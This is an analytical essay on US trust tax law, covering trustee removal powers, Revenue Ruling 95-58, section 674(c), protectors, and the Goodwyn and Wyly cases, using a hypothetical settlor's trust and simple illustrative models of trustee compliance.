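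The ruling describes a safe arrangement, but other arrangements are not necessarily taxable. The regulations attribute the trustee's powers to a settlor who can appoint herself, and the IRS has withdrawn the ruling that went further. It is therefore unclear whether the trustee's powers would be attributed to Ruth if she could appoint her brother but not herself. She could rely on the reasoning in *Wall*, but no ruling would protect her, and she might have to take the IRS to court.

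Letter ruling 200006027 involved a drafting error in the removal clause of a trust that a husband and wife created before 1985. The clause let them replace the trustees with another person or party, "one of whom" was neither the grantor nor a related or subordinate party. The husband's attorney, who drafted the trust, had meant to write "none of whom is either". As written, the clause could allow the husband to appoint himself or a relative as long as one other trustee was independent. The trust could then have counted in the estate of whichever spouse held the power, and it could have lost its exemption from the generation-skipping transfer tax, a separate tax on gifts that pass to grandchildren and later generations.

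The bank that served as cotrustee asked an Ohio court to correct the clause, and the court did so, retroactive to the day the couple signed it. A lower state court's decision does not bind the IRS, so the IRS (2000) considered the state's law for itself before agreeing. It confirmed that the trust was safe from estate, generation-skipping and income taxes. The attorney who drafted the clause had been one of the original trustees, and the IRS did not object to him. The letter does not settle the question about Ruth's brother, because the faulty clause could also have let the settlors appoint themselves.

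Ruling 95-58 also sets no condition on who is trustee when the settlor dies. It concerns the successors that the settlor may appoint, so a settlor could name her sister as the first trustee, much as Vak named his son, and limit only the replacements. The IRS also did not discuss a properly independent successor who had promised in advance to follow the settlor's instructions. In *Wall*, the court had declined to infer such a promise and left open what it would do if the IRS proved one.

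### Where the estate and income tax tests differ

Ruling 95-58 takes its list of people from the income tax rules, but it leaves out section 674(c)'s allowance for half the trustees to be on that list and the chance to disprove subservience. If the clause lets Ruth appoint someone on the list, the ruling doesn't protect her, even if she never does so.

Leaving out the test of subservience makes sense for a power that the settlor may never use. If Ruth could have appointed her brother but died without doing so, he would have no record as trustee, and under that test her executor would have to prove how he would have behaved.

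The table assumes that the trustee has wide discretion and that the trust meets the other conditions of section 674(c).

| Successor Ruth may appoint | Estate tax: Ruling 95-58 | Income tax: section 674(c) |
|---|---|---|
| An unconnected bank | Protected | Passes |
| Her oldest friend | Protected | Passes |
| Her sister, alongside a cotrustee who must always be independent | Not protected | Passes, because only half are related |
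| Her brother, as sole trustee | Not protected | Passes only if he is proved not to be subservient |
| Her husband, living apart with no court decree | Protected on its wording | Fails, because the Code treats him as Ruth |
| Herself | Trust counts in her estate | Fails |

The ruling is stricter than the other test about siblings but looser about an estranged husband. A lawyer who wants both results has to satisfy both tests, usually by barring the settlor from appointing anyone on the list, or the settlor's spouse, as trustee.

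### When a beneficiary can replace the trustee

Now suppose Nina holds the removal power instead of Ruth. Sections 2036 and 2038 apply only to someone who put property into the trust, so they would affect Nina only if she had added her own savings. But she can benefit from the trust herself, so two other sections become relevant.

Under section 2041, a person's estate includes property over which they held a general power of appointment at death, whether or not they ever used it, if the power was created after October 21, 1942. Under section 2514, the gift tax counterpart, using or giving up such a power during life counts as a gift. A power that the holder could use for their own benefit is not a general power if it is limited to their health, education, support or maintenance, or if they can use it only together with someone who has a substantial interest in the property and would lose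 by a payment to the holder.

The regulations contain a rule like the one for settlors. If the trustee can pay principal to Nina without limit, and Nina can dismiss the trustee and appoint anyone, including herself, she has a general power. The resulting tax can be high because Nina, unlike Ruth, has no earlier gift that counts against her exemption. If she owned $12 million and died in 2026 with such a power over the $8 million trust, her taxable total would be $20 million and her estate would owe $2 million, compared with nothing if she had not held the power.

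The harder case is again a holder who can appoint someone else as trustee but not themselves. The IRS ruled on such a case for one family in 1989, in letter ruling 8916032. *Trustee Removal Powers* (1991), an article for practising lawyers, warned its readers about the ruling. The surviving spouse was a beneficiary of a trust that the dead spouse had created, and could replace the corporate trustee. A majority of the beneficiaries had to approve the replacement, but the surviving spouse also voted for the minor children and so had enough votes. The trustee could pay for the children's support.

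The IRS reasoned that the surviving parent could find a cooperative trustee, and that payments for the children would relieve the parent of a legal duty to support them. The parent therefore had a general power of appointment, even though the payments were limited to health, education, support and maintenance, because a payment that discharges the holder's legal obligation benefits the holder. Once the children grew up, the parent would lose the majority and the power would lapse. But the parent was still entitled to income from the trust, so the IRS would have counted the property in the parent's estate even then.

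The IRS relied on the 1979 ruling to treat replacing a trustee as controlling one. The article pointed out that this extended a rule about settlors to people who had never owned the property, and that it affected ordinary wills that left money in trust for a surviving spouse. Critics had attacked both rulings. The IRS revoked the 1979 ruling in 1995, which removed the main support for the letter. The point about support obligations does not depend on that ruling and still matters when a parent serves as trustee for young children.

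Ruling 95-58 concerns only settlors, but the IRS has applied it to beneficiaries in letter rulings. These are not precedent, but they show how the IRS reasons. In *Private Letter Ruling 201702017* (2017), a settlor's son could remove any trustee of his own trust but had to appoint an independent replacement. The IRS treated this as equivalent to the 1995 ruling, which it described as requiring a replacement who is not related or subordinate "to the powerholder", although that ruling mentioned only the settlor. The son's trust was stricter than it needed to be, because an independent trustee could not be related or subordinate to the settlor, the settlor's spouse or any of their descendants. The son was also barred from taking part in decisions about discretionary payments.

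The IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201641020* (2016) dealt with two sisters who were both trustees and beneficiaries, with unlimited discretion to pay themselves. While both were alive, neither had a general power of appointment, because the survivor would control the trust alone and each therefore had a reason to object to payments to the other. After one died, the other might have a general power over the whole trust. The IRS approved the sisters' proposal to resign in favour of two unrelated trustees, with each sister naming the successor to one of them if a vacancy arose.

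As the letter describes the amendment, each sister's appointee had to be independent of that sister. The IRS concluded that every successor would be independent of both sisters, which does not quite follow. Each sister could apparently have appointed the other's husband, who is only her brother-in-law. A lawyer copying the arrangement would do better to write a clause that requires independence from both sisters.

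In the IRS's *Private Letter Ruling 201642027* (2016), a majority of the adult beneficiaries could replace a corporate trustee with court approval. The successor had to be unrelated to them and manage a minimum amount of assets. The IRS found no general power of appointment, but it relied on the fact that the instrument limited payments to those for health, education, support and maintenance, so the ruling is weak evidence that the independence requirement alone would have been enough.

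Who counts as related depends on who holds the power. If Nina holds it, the successor must be independent of her, which rules out her mother, Ruth, and her husband while they live together. She could appoint Ruth's brother, because uncles are not on the list. If Ruth holds the power, she could appoint Nina's husband but not her own brother. A trust that gives the power to both of them needs a clause covering both sets of relatives.

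The trust for Mrs Wall's daughter gave both women the power to remove and replace the trustee, but required a successor to be independent only of Mrs Wall. Under the reasoning of letter ruling 8916032, the daughter could have had a general power of appointment. The Tax Court had no reason to consider this, because the case was about her mother's estate.

Letter ruling 200024007 concerned four trusts from before October 1979, in which the settlor's widow could remove any trustee and appoint anyone, including herself. As trustee, she could not take part in decisions about payments to herself or her descendants. The IRS (2000) concluded that the removal power did not give her a general power of appointment. It noted that trusts exempt under the 1981 ruling stayed exempt after the IRS revoked that ruling, even if they failed the 1995 test.

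By then the widow had used the power several times. She had replaced an unrelated trustee with her son. Later she had replaced her son in two of the trusts, and her daughter in the other two, with another unrelated person. The IRS declined to give an opinion on her past or future use of the power, because that was a question of fact it would not decide in advance.

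## How a settlor keeps control through compliant appointees

The IRS approved the widow's removal power without taking a position on how she had used it. Most of the tax rules likewise limit whom a settlor can appoint and leave the appointee's later conduct to trust law. If Ruth regrets giving up control of the $5 million, she can look within those limits for a compliant appointee, meaning a trustee or protector who passes the formal test of independence but does what she wants.

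### Appointing someone loyal

Ruth could dismiss the bank and make her oldest friend the sole trustee. The appointment passes both tax tests because friends are not on the section 672(c) list. Ruth would not have to threaten or promise anything, because her friend has trusted her judgment for decades and will probably trust it about Nina.

A settlor can control a trust without any legal power over it if the trustees are willing to follow his wishes. In *Estate of Goodwyn*, the trustees were two attorneys who let the settlor make every investment decision and choose how much, if anything, each beneficiary received. The IRS argued that he was the trustee in fact, but the Tax Court ruled against it on both the estate tax (1973) and the income tax (1976). *Resurrection of "De Facto Trustee" Concept* (Akers, 2014) explains that the attorneys were still legally answerable for whatever the settlor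 did on their behalf and could have taken charge at any time. He therefore had no enforceable right, only "persuasive control" over receptive trustees.

The court also could not see how to decide when agreement became control, because settlors naturally choose trustees they expect to respect their wishes. This practical argument is better than the one about liability, since liability helps beneficiaries only if one of them finds out and sues. In 2014, a federal judge in the Wyly case rejected *Goodwyn*, the 1976 decision, but until then, according to Akers, lawyers had relied on it even when naming close relatives as trustees.

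English judges worried about loyalty long before the tax rules existed. In *Wilding v Bolder*, Romilly (1855) refused to appoint a near relative of the beneficiaries as trustee unless he could find nobody else. In his experience, the worst breaches came from relatives who could not resist the beneficiaries' pleading. His concern was pressure from beneficiaries rather than settlors, but his reasoning applies to anyone who finds it hard to refuse the person asking, and Ruth's friend may find it harder than her brother does.

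### Threatening removal

Ruth could also keep the bank and make it worry about losing the trust. The bank also passes both tests, and under *Wall* a threat to dismiss it does not count as a right to direct its payments.

Greenleaf Trust, a professional trustee, called it "naïve" to think that it would completely ignore a protector who could fire it at any time. It wondered whether it might subconsciously attend to the protector's expectations at the beneficiaries' expense. It also foresaw sending the protector more reports and accounts than the instrument required, which would add to the trust's costs. These concerns are hard to dismiss as an outsider's suspicion because they come from a trustee, but one firm's view does not show how often trustees give in.

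A simple model shows what the bank has to weigh. It is the author's own illustration, with invented figures. The bank complies with an improper request if

*r* × *F* > *d* × *L*

where *r* is the chance that refusing leads to removal, *F* is the fees the bank would then lose, *d* is the chance that someone proves the breach and enforces a remedy, and *L* is what that would cost the bank.

Suppose the bank earns $50,000 a year from the trust and expects to do so for another sixteen years, so *F* is $800,000. If *r* is 0.5, refusing costs the bank $400,000 on average. If *L* is $3 million and *d* is 0.1, complying costs it $300,000 on average, so it complies. If *d* is 0.2, complying costs $600,000 and the bank refuses. The two costs are equal when *d* is about 13%, so a modest improvement in the beneficiaries' ability to catch a breach could change the bank's decision.

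The size of *L* depends on what Ruth wants. If she asks the bank to buy Nina a house that the trust does not permit, a court can make the bank restore the money from its own funds. If she asks it to refuse to pay for Nina's nursing degree, the usual remedy is an order to pay for it, so the bank risks little beyond legal costs. If *L* is then $100,000 and *d* is 0.2, the expected cost of obeying Ruth is $20,000, and the bank would comply even if it thought there was just a 3% chance of losing the trust. On these figures, a threat of removal works much better for withholding money than for extracting it, and withholding money may be all a parent needs to influence an adult child.

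### Replacing trustees until one complies

If the bank refuses, Ruth can try another, and for tax purposes the tenth independent bank is as acceptable as the first. If a share *s* of the eligible candidates would comply and she picks at random, her chance of finding a compliant one within *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. This formula is also only an illustration, because nobody knows the true share.

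| Share who would comply | 3 tries | 5 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Even if nine candidates in ten would refuse Ruth, she would find a compliant one within ten tries about two times in three. In practice she could interview candidates first, as Judge Rice pointed out about Corning. If interviews doubled her chance on each try from 10% to 20%, five tries would give her about the same odds as ten without interviews. A trustee who promised obedience in advance would breach its duty, but Ruth could learn a lot from how a trust officer talks about "respecting the family's wishes".

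Each dismissal also makes the next threat more believable. The bank that refused when *d* was 0.2 put *r*, its chance of losing the trust, at 0.5. If its predecessor had just lost the trust for refusing Ruth, the bank might put *r* at 0.8, and its expected loss of $640,000 in fees would then outweigh the $600,000 risk of complying.

Ruth could replace trustees too often, though. A bank that expects to last only two years whatever it does has just $100,000 in fees to protect, so it has little reason to take a legal risk for her. Careful banks might also decline the appointment once they heard about the turnover, leaving her with the less careful banks she is looking for.

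### Letters of wishes

In a letter of wishes, the settlor tells the trustees how she hopes they will use their discretion. The letter does not bind them, so it gives Ruth no "legally enforceable power" of the kind that *Byrum* required for estate tax. It also does not change who the trustees are, so it does not affect the count under section 674(c).

Trustees can properly consider such a letter, since the settlor knows the family and they may not, but they should not treat it as an instruction. If a bank has followed Ruth's letter for ten years, it may have stopped using its own judgment, or the letter may have contained sensible advice. A better test of the bank's independence is how it handled something the letter did not foresee. If Ruth wrote that Nina should get no money for study, and Nina asks for it fifteen years later with two children to support, an independent trustee would consider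 the request afresh and record its reasons.

Jersey judges have varied in how much weight they give the settlor's wishes. *A and 6 others v C and 13 others* (Briggs and Richards, 2026) quotes a 2021 decision by Sir Michael Birt, who thought a settlor would expect a protector to be able to refuse consent, in line with the settlor's views, to a large payment to a young grandchild. In *A and B Trusts*, the court removed a protector who saw himself as the enforcer of the settlor's wishes and had sided with one part of a divided family. He had not been dishonest, according to *Accountability For Protectors Across Jurisdictions* (Cahill, 2026). The two decisions are compatible if a protector may use the settlor's wishes as a guide to what is good for the beneficiaries but must make up his own mind.

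### A protector whom the settlor can replace

Ruth could give the removal power to Orr and keep a power to replace Orr. According to a 2017 American Bar Association article, Americans who set up foreign trusts in the 1980s often named a friend, attorney or close associate as protector, with power to change the trustee. The Wyly brothers' trusts had three such protectors.

This arrangement passes both tax tests because they concern trustees, and Orr is not one. The trust instrument would have to bar Ruth from naming herself protector. Otherwise, she could take over the removal power and whatever freedom Orr had in choosing trustees. If she took sweeping powers as protector, a court might decide that she had never really given the property away, as an English court did in the case of Sergei Pugachev's trusts.

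In the compliance model, Orr's *F* is the legal work that Ruth's company sends him, which could be most of his income. If he owes the beneficiaries no enforceable duty when he uses the removal power, his *L* is zero, and any risk of losing that work is enough to make him comply. Whether he owes such a duty depends on the instrument and on state law. In *When Is a Trust Protector a Fiduciary?*, Ausness (2014) argued that protectors should owe duties of good faith, loyalty, impartiality and independence, but that settlors should be able to modify those duties in the instrument. A settlor like Ruth could therefore reduce Orr's potential liability.

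Scholars who analyse trusts in terms of agency costs have mostly welcomed protectors. A protector can watch the trustee when the beneficiaries are too young or too poorly informed to do so, needs no skill in managing investments, and can go on watching after the settlor dies. Mondaq's *Protecting beneficiaries from protectors* quotes an argument for choosing a protector over a cotrustee. If the trustee makes the decisions and the protector only checks them, the two have fewer favours to trade, though they may still trade some. That reasoning depends on the protector and the trustee answering to different people. In Ruth's arrangement, Orr fears losing Ruth's business and the bank fears Orr, so both answer to her.

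Some protectors must also consent before the trustee can make a payment. In a case that Briggs and Richards decided for the Privy Council, Bermuda's final court of appeal, the trustees wanted to divide family trusts worth billions of pounds between two branches of the family, starting from a two-thirds to one-third split. The protectors thought this unfair and doubted that it served the beneficiaries. Two Bermudian courts held that protectors could check only whether reasonable trustees could make the proposal. Macfarlanes' *The role of the protector* explains that the Privy Council held that fiduciary protectors (those who must act for the beneficiaries) may by default use their own judgment within their duties.

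That discretion lets an independent protector protect beneficiaries better, but it also lets a compliant one do more for the settlor. Giving Orr a consent power would take Ruth's trust outside section 674(c), but she may not need to give him one, because the bank will hesitate to make a payment he dislikes if it knows he can dismiss it.

### Fees and information

Ruth's company could also give the bank business unrelated to the trust. That would not put the bank on the section 672(c) list, but it would raise *F* in the model. The bank that refused Ruth when *d* was 0.2 would comply once *F* passed $1.2 million. If her company's accounts brought the bank another $30,000 a year over the same sixteen years, *F* would be $1.28 million. Ruth could remind the bank how much it valued her company's business without mentioning the trust.

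Control through information is harder to notice. Suppose the trust also holds shares in Ruth's company, and the bank must decide whether to sell them. Ruth supplies the accounts and forecasts. The bank may decide honestly, but on figures she selected, and its file will show a careful process. No formal test covers this, since section 672(c) does not address who supplies the facts.

The same thing can happen with facts about the family. Briggs and Richards observed that offshore trustees, usually local trust companies, rarely know the settlor's family well. In the lower court, Judge Kawaley had thought protectors could be useful as a "communications bridge" between beneficiaries and trustees. If Orr fills that role, the bank learns about Nina from her mother's lawyer.

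### Where the compliance model fails

The compliance model fits a bank threatened with removal much better than it fits a loyal friend. Ruth's friend probably takes no fee, so *F* is zero and the model predicts that she will always refuse, but Ruth chose her because she will comply. The model also leaves out trustees who have the wrong facts and trust officers who would refuse an improper request however large the fee at stake.

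Complying could also damage the bank's reputation. If a court found that the bank had taken orders from Ruth, other customers might leave and its regulator might investigate. If these risks raised *L* from $3 million to $5 million, the bank would refuse even when *d* was only 0.1. But settlors and their lawyers choose most trustees, and many of them may avoid a bank known for standing up to settlors. Regulators also have to learn of a breach before they can punish it.

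Agency-cost scholars favour making trustees easier to remove. In the model, the threat of dismissal does make trustees work harder, but for whoever holds the power to remove them. A rule that makes removal easier therefore needs to be read together with the rule on who may remove trustees.

Nobody outside the bank can observe *r* or *d*, so the model cannot predict what a particular bank will do. It is more useful for comparing arrangements. For example, adding a beneficiary who receives regular accounts and can afford a lawyer raises *d* without changing who is related to whom.

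### The law on improper appointments

Trust law also limits how a holder may use the removal power. Lawyers call it fraud on a power to use a power for a purpose other than the one it was given for, even if nobody acts dishonestly. In *Grand View v Wong* (2022), the Privy Council held that a trustee had misused powers to add and exclude beneficiaries. According to XXIV Old Buildings' *Elspeth Talbot Rice KC leads team to victory in the Privy Council*, the court preferred the name "proper purpose rule" and held that a power's purpose is fixed objectively on the day the trust begins. Under that approach, Ruth could not successfully claim years later that she had always meant the removal clause as a way to direct payments, unless the trust instrument and the circumstances in which it was made supported her.

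Courts had already applied similar thinking to the choice of trustees. In *Re Skeats' Settlement* (1889), Mr Justice Kay treated the power to appoint trustees as fiduciary and thought it improper for its holders to appoint themselves, because "a man should not be judge in his own case". English legislation has since allowed people using the default statutory power to appoint themselves. In *Re Brockbank* (1948), the beneficiaries, all adults, wanted the remaining trustee to appoint their candidate. He appointed someone else, and the court refused to interfere because the choice was his. By the same reasoning, Orr should not simply appoint whomever Ruth names.

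In a recent Jersey family dispute, the parties accepted that the power to appoint trustees was fiduciary, according to *Being rational in the exercise of powers of appointment and removal* by the offshore law firm Ogier. A summary by Ogier states that the appointor must act in good faith and in the interests of the beneficiaries as a whole, consider only relevant matters, and reach a decision open to a reasonable appointor. In *Jasmine Trustees* (2015), the Royal Court declared appointments of protectors and trustees invalid at a beneficiary's request, a step that Mondaq's *Invalid appointments of protectors and trustees* calls exceptional. Cahill adds that a trust deed can provide that the power is not fiduciary.

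Suppose Orr dismisses the bank because it agreed to pay for Nina's degree, and replaces it with one that will refuse. In Jersey he would probably have breached these duties, but Nina would still have to prove his reason. The new bank might also charge less, which would give Orr a respectable explanation. Nina could also have trouble obtaining his correspondence with Ruth, who is his client.

She may do better by asking a court to remove Orr. In Jersey and Guernsey she would not have to show misconduct. According to Cahill, courts there consider whether keeping the protector in office harms the beneficiaries and the running of the trust, and a Guernsey court removed a protector after trust and confidence had broken down beyond repair. This test makes a compliant protector easier to remove, but it could also be used against an independent one whom the family dislikes. In one dispute described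 by Mondaq, protectors refused to step down and said they did not have to "simply do what they are told". The trustee and a beneficiary accused them of protecting their own financial interests.

Courts can also split the choice of trustee between two sides. An English case summarised by Law Journals involved a concern that beneficiaries might overbear "unsuitable or compliant trustees". Both arrangements before the court let one side nominate a trustee and the other veto the nomination, and the court considered the power to nominate fiduciary. If Ruth's trust gave Nina a veto over Orr's nominees, Ruth could not try one bank after another without Nina's agreement.

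These remedies all depend on the holder owing the beneficiaries a duty. Mills & Reeve noted that a beneficiary in another offshore dispute could ask a court to remove the protectors only because they were fiduciaries. If Ruth's American trust freed Orr from any duty in using the removal power, and state law allowed that, Nina might have no claim against him.

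## The Wyly trusts and the dispute over practical control

Nina may have no claim against Orr, but the IRS does not need her to sue. If Ruth really runs the trust through a compliant bank, the IRS can try to tax her as though the trust instrument gave her that control. The Tax Court decided in *Goodwyn* that the IRS may not do this, but a federal judge in New York rejected that reasoning in 2014 in the Wyly case.

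### A settlor who decided everything

Hilton Goodwyn was a lawyer in Richmond, Virginia, who dealt in real estate and second mortgages. In 1943 and 1944 he put properties into trusts for his sons and other relatives, with himself, his wife and his brother as trustees. His brother died in 1951, and Goodwyn and his wife resigned in 1956. Relatives replaced them with two attorneys: Lloyd Richards, the law librarian of Virginia's highest court, and Charles Russell, who was to receive $50 a month.

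On paper the two men had broad discretion over investments and payments. According to the U.S. Tax Court's *Estate of Goodwyn v. Commissioner* (1973), they came to Goodwyn's office from time to time to sign blank checks, which his employees filled in as he directed. They also signed tax returns that his staff had prepared. All the trusts they served shared one bank account, and Goodwyn kept the trusts' records in the same books as those of his own property. Until a few years before Goodwyn's death, most of the beneficiaries knew the two men only as names on the checks he sent them.

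After Goodwyn died in 1962, the IRS claimed another $2.3 million in estate tax, mainly by counting property held by the trusts and other entities he ran as part of his estate. Its argument depended on *Byrum*, then before the Supreme Court, which ruled against the government. Judge Quealy of the Tax Court applied the Supreme Court's definition of a right as something legally enforceable. Goodwyn's control would count only if the trust instrument reserved it or he had "some form of agreement" with the trustees, and the IRS had shown neither.

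Quealy (1976) then reached the same result on income tax in *Estate of Goodwyn v. Commissioner*, where the IRS wanted about $168,000 for 1956 and $212,000 for 1957. According to Quimbee's *Estate of Hilton W. Goodwyn*, a summary for law students, both sides agreed that Goodwyn had controlled the trusts in practice and had reserved no power over them. Quealy also read section 674(c) as concerning enforceable rights, although the Supreme Court had been interpreting a different section.

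Goodwyn could not dismiss the two attorneys, so fear of removal probably explains little of their behaviour. For some of the trusts, he had named seven people in whom he had "most implicit confidence" to fill any vacancy, including both attorneys. He seems to have relied on loyalty or indifference, as Ruth would with her oldest friend.

His control did cost the estate money in another way. In 1960 his wife created a trust, to which she gave $102,350 in all. When he died two years later, it held over $1 million, more than $850,000 of it unexplained. Goodwyn's practical control had not been enough to make him the owner of the other trusts, but the Tax Court reasoned that because he managed all the family's property, he must have moved the money into this one. It added the unexplained amount to his estate under a rule on gifts made shortly before death.

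### How the Wylys ran their trusts

Sam and Charles Wyly, two Texas businessmen, sat on the boards of four public companies, including the retailer Michaels Stores. The companies paid them partly in stock options. From 1992 the brothers moved options to companies owned by trusts on the Isle of Man, an offshore financial centre, in exchange for private annuities, which promised regular payments starting years later. If the trusts were independent, they could sell the shares and reinvest the profits, and the brothers would pay no US tax until the annuity payments began.

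The Wylys created the 1992 trusts themselves. For a later group, their agents recruited two foreigners to pose as settlors. One supposedly contributed a dollar and a debt of $24,999, which the trust immediately forgave. The other contributed $100 and signed letters thanking the Wylys for their friendship, though he had never met them. His company soon got work as trustee of several Wyly trusts.

Securities law requires directors to disclose shares over which they have voting or investment power. Disclosing the trusts' shares would have meant admitting some control over the trustees, and the brothers did not disclose them. In 2014 a jury found them liable for securities fraud and other violations, and Judge Shira Scheindlin had to decide how much of their gain to take back. She measured the gain largely by the tax they had avoided, so she had to determine whether the trusts were grantor trusts.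 Her findings are in *SEC v. Samuel Wyly, et al.* (Scheindlin, 2014).

The trustees were professional management companies. Three protectors could remove and replace them, and also relayed the brothers' wishes. The table shows whether each protector is on the section 672(c) list.

| Protector | Position | Related or subordinate? |
|---|---|---|
| Michael French | The family's lawyer, with an outside firm | Probably not. He also sat on the Michaels Stores board, but a director is not an employee for that reason alone |
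| Sharyl Robertson | Finance chief of the Wyly family office | Almost certainly, as an employee of the brothers or of a company they controlled |
| Michelle Boucher | Finance chief of the Irish Trust Company, a Wyly-related company in the Cayman Islands | Yes, if the brothers and the trusts held significant voting stock in it. The opinion does not give its ownership |

The answers made no difference under section 674(c), which counts only trustees. Even counting the protectors as trustees might not have helped the government. In a trust with one independent trustee company and these three protectors, if Robertson and Boucher were both related and subservient and French was not on the list, two of the four would count toward the limit, and the section allows up to half.

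Scheindlin found that every securities transaction the trustees made followed a Wyly recommendation, and that they never declined one. The brothers' trial lawyer conceded most of this, telling the jury that the trustees had "almost always" followed recommendations about the four companies because nobody knew those companies better than the Wylys.

That explanation does not cover the Edinburgh Fund. On September 26, 1998, Boucher recommended that one of the trusts invest $10 million in it. Two days later she told the trustee that Sam Wyly's son-in-law ran the fund and that it had no prospectus or subscription documents. The trustee agreed to send instructions to the broker anyway. The next day Boucher called to say that the fund had already started trading and needed the money urgently.

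Sometimes the family's instructions went directly to brokers rather than through the trustees. In October 2001 Keeley Hennington, who had replaced Robertson at the family office, told Lehman Brothers to sell 100,000 Michaels Stores shares held by an Isle of Man company. Charles Wyly had asked for the sale, and nobody contacted the trustees first. In June 2002 Sam Wyly told a broker to keep 100,000 Tyco shares that a trustee had ordered sold on Wyly's own recommendation.

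The trusts also bought real estate in Dallas and Aspen for the Wylys' use, along with art, jewellery and furniture. In a 1999 fax, Robertson wrote that the protectors recommended that one trust "consider the purchase of collectibles and artwork". She attached invoices for $224,287.26 and asked for the money as soon as possible because the sellers needed immediate payment. Her wording left the decision to the trustee, but the family had apparently already made the purchases.

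### Why the independent trustees did not save them

Scheindlin reduced section 674(c) to three questions. The deeds gave the trustees discretion over payments, which answered the first. The trustees were neither the settlors nor on the list of related or subordinate parties, which answered the second. The remaining question was whether they could use their powers without anyone else's approval or consent.

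The brothers cited *Goodwyn* to argue that the deeds let only the trustees decide, so nobody else's approval was legally necessary. Scheindlin disagreed, based on what had happened in practice. She found that the trustees had made no meaningful decision about income or principal except at the brothers' request. The brothers could also use the protectors, who were "all loyal Wyly agents", to replace any trustee who stopped obeying.

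Scheindlin relied on the doctrine of substance over form, under which courts determine tax by what people did rather than what their documents describe. Courts often use it to decide whether a whole trust is a sham. They ask whether the settlor's relationship to the property changed, whether the trustee was independent, whether other people gained a real interest, and whether the settlor respected the restrictions in the deed. Scheindlin used the doctrine more narrowly. In her view, a genuine trust can still lose a particular tax exception if it meets the conditions only on paper.

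Other cases supported this, so *Goodwyn* was never the only line of authority. In *Schulz*, an appeals court held in 1982 that some carefully drafted trusts broke the grantor trust rules "in substance, if not in form". A Florida court used the same reasoning in 2004 against trusts whose trustees were "not really independent".

Her analysis of the statute is less thorough. She quoted a treatise by Robert Danforth, the brothers' own expert, who thought it would defeat the purpose of the rule "to require an independent trustee to act with the consent of the grantor". But the deeds imposed no such requirement, and the case depended on whether the trustees' habit of obeying the brothers amounted to one.

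Scheindlin also had to connect the evidence to payments, because section 674 concerns who benefits from a trust and much of the evidence was about buying and selling shares. She did this through the personal purchases. The Wylys and their relatives were beneficiaries, so trustees who bought houses and art for them were in effect paying beneficiaries on the settlors' orders. The invoices therefore matter more here than the share sales. Under the 1992 deeds, no American beneficiary was supposed to receive a distribution until two years after the settlor's death.

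### What the brothers owed

Scheindlin put the avoided tax at about $112 million for Sam and $59 million for Charles, who had died in 2011. She added a quarter of their profits on unregistered shares, roughly $17 million, plus interest. The final judgment in February 2015 was for $198.1 million against Sam and $101.2 million against Charles's estate, about $299 million in total.

Sam and Dee, Charles's widow, filed for bankruptcy in October 2014. The IRS then claimed about $2.04 billion from Sam and $1.24 billion from Dee in taxes and penalties. It asked the bankruptcy judge to hold them to the New York findings without a second trial on the same facts. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas agreed in *In re Samuel E. Wyly, et al* (2015).

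That decision applied issue preclusion, a rule that stops a losing party from reopening a point that another court has already decided. It did not endorse Scheindlin's reading of section 674(c), and arguing that her conclusions were wrong did not help the Wylys. The opinion also mentions testimony from the New York trial that Sam had joked about firing the trustees if they acted independently. Scheindlin cited the joke when she refused the brothers a new trial. A trustee who heard it would have had reason to think that *r*, the chance in the compliance model that refusing leads to removal, was high.

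The same bankruptcy court's decision in *In re Wyly* (2016) started from the facts that preclusion had settled. Judge Barbara Houser did not believe Sam's testimony, according to The Texas Lawbook, a legal news service. She thought the only reason to create 16 Isle of Man trusts and 38 offshore companies was to make the money too hard for tax authorities to trace. Press reports that summer put Sam's resulting debt to the IRS at about $1.11 billion, several times the securities judgment against him.

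Later that year Houser moved Dee's case from reorganisation to liquidation (Curriden, 2016, *Judge Changes Dee Wyly Bankruptcy from Reorganization to Liquidation*). The litigation continued, and the court issued another *In re Wyly* decision (2018) in a dispute between the IRS and two family members who were trustees of a Wyly trust.

### The case against the ruling

The most direct objection rests on the last sentence of section 671, which rules out taxing a settlor for dominion and control alone. Scheindlin's main finding was control. She quoted the sentence in her summary of the law but did not return to it.

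In the judge's defense, she did apply a specific rule. The broad rule in section 674(a) covered the Wyly trusts unless they qualified for an exception, and she held that the brothers had not met the terms of the exception they claimed. This defense is sound as far as it goes, but if "without the approval or consent of any other person" means that the trustee must not habitually agree with the settlor, the exception brings back the test of dominion and control.

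The word "subservient" in section 674(c) can support either side. It shows that Congress cared whether trustees do what the settlor wants. But Congress applied the word only to people on the list of related or subordinate parties, which suggests that it chose not to test anyone else for subservience. The literal reading seems to fit the text better, at least for a trustee who considers each request and usually agrees.

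*Byrum* is a weaker objection than it looks because the Supreme Court was defining a "right" in section 2036(a)(2), whereas section 674(a) refers to a "power of disposition". Quealy applied the definition to section 674 because the two sections serve similar purposes. The analogy is reasonable, but a court could still read section 674 differently without contradicting the Supreme Court.

### How much compliance is too much

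Quealy's practical objection was the "insuperable problem" of deciding how much compliance by trustees amounts to control.

Congress does not seem to have thought this problem unsolvable, since courts face it whenever a settlor tries to prove that a relative is not subservient. But if the evidence about Ruth's brother is unclear, the presumption lets the court decide against her, and no presumption covers the bank.

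A count of refusals will not settle the question. Suppose a conscientious bank would refuse one request in twenty. It would approve ten in a row about 60% of the time, so ten approvals prove almost nothing. It would approve sixty in a row only about 5% of the time, so sixty approvals look suspicious. But if Ruth's requests are sensible and a conscientious bank would refuse only one in a hundred, it would approve sixty in a row 55% of the time. These rates are invented, but they show why the Wylys' lawyer had a fair point about the four companies, since a trustee with no reason to refuse a request will have no refusals on file.

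The content of the requests is better evidence. An independent trustee might well accept a founder's advice on when to sell shares in his own company, but would be very unlikely to put $10 million into his son-in-law's fund without any documents. The sales made without the trustees are even stronger evidence, because the trustees heard about them only afterwards and so could not have agreed to them beforehand.

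### Extreme facts and narrower grounds

Akers, writing for a firm that acts as a trustee, wondered whether terrible facts had simply led to bad law. The trusts had false settlors, there was a fraud verdict against the Wylys, and trustees took part in the deception. Scheindlin could have reached the same result on narrower grounds.

The protectors of the 1992 trusts could add charities as beneficiaries, which breaks a rule in section 674(c). The law firm Morgan Lewis had warned French in 1993 that this power probably made one of the trusts a grantor trust. Scheindlin set out the rule but did not include it in her three questions. Section 679 was another possible ground for grantor trust status. It taxes an American who transfers property to a foreign trust with American beneficiaries, unless the trust pays fair market value. Charles Lubar, the Morgan Lewis partner who advised on the trusts,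 doubted that the annuities met that standard. Scheindlin said she did not need to decide the point.

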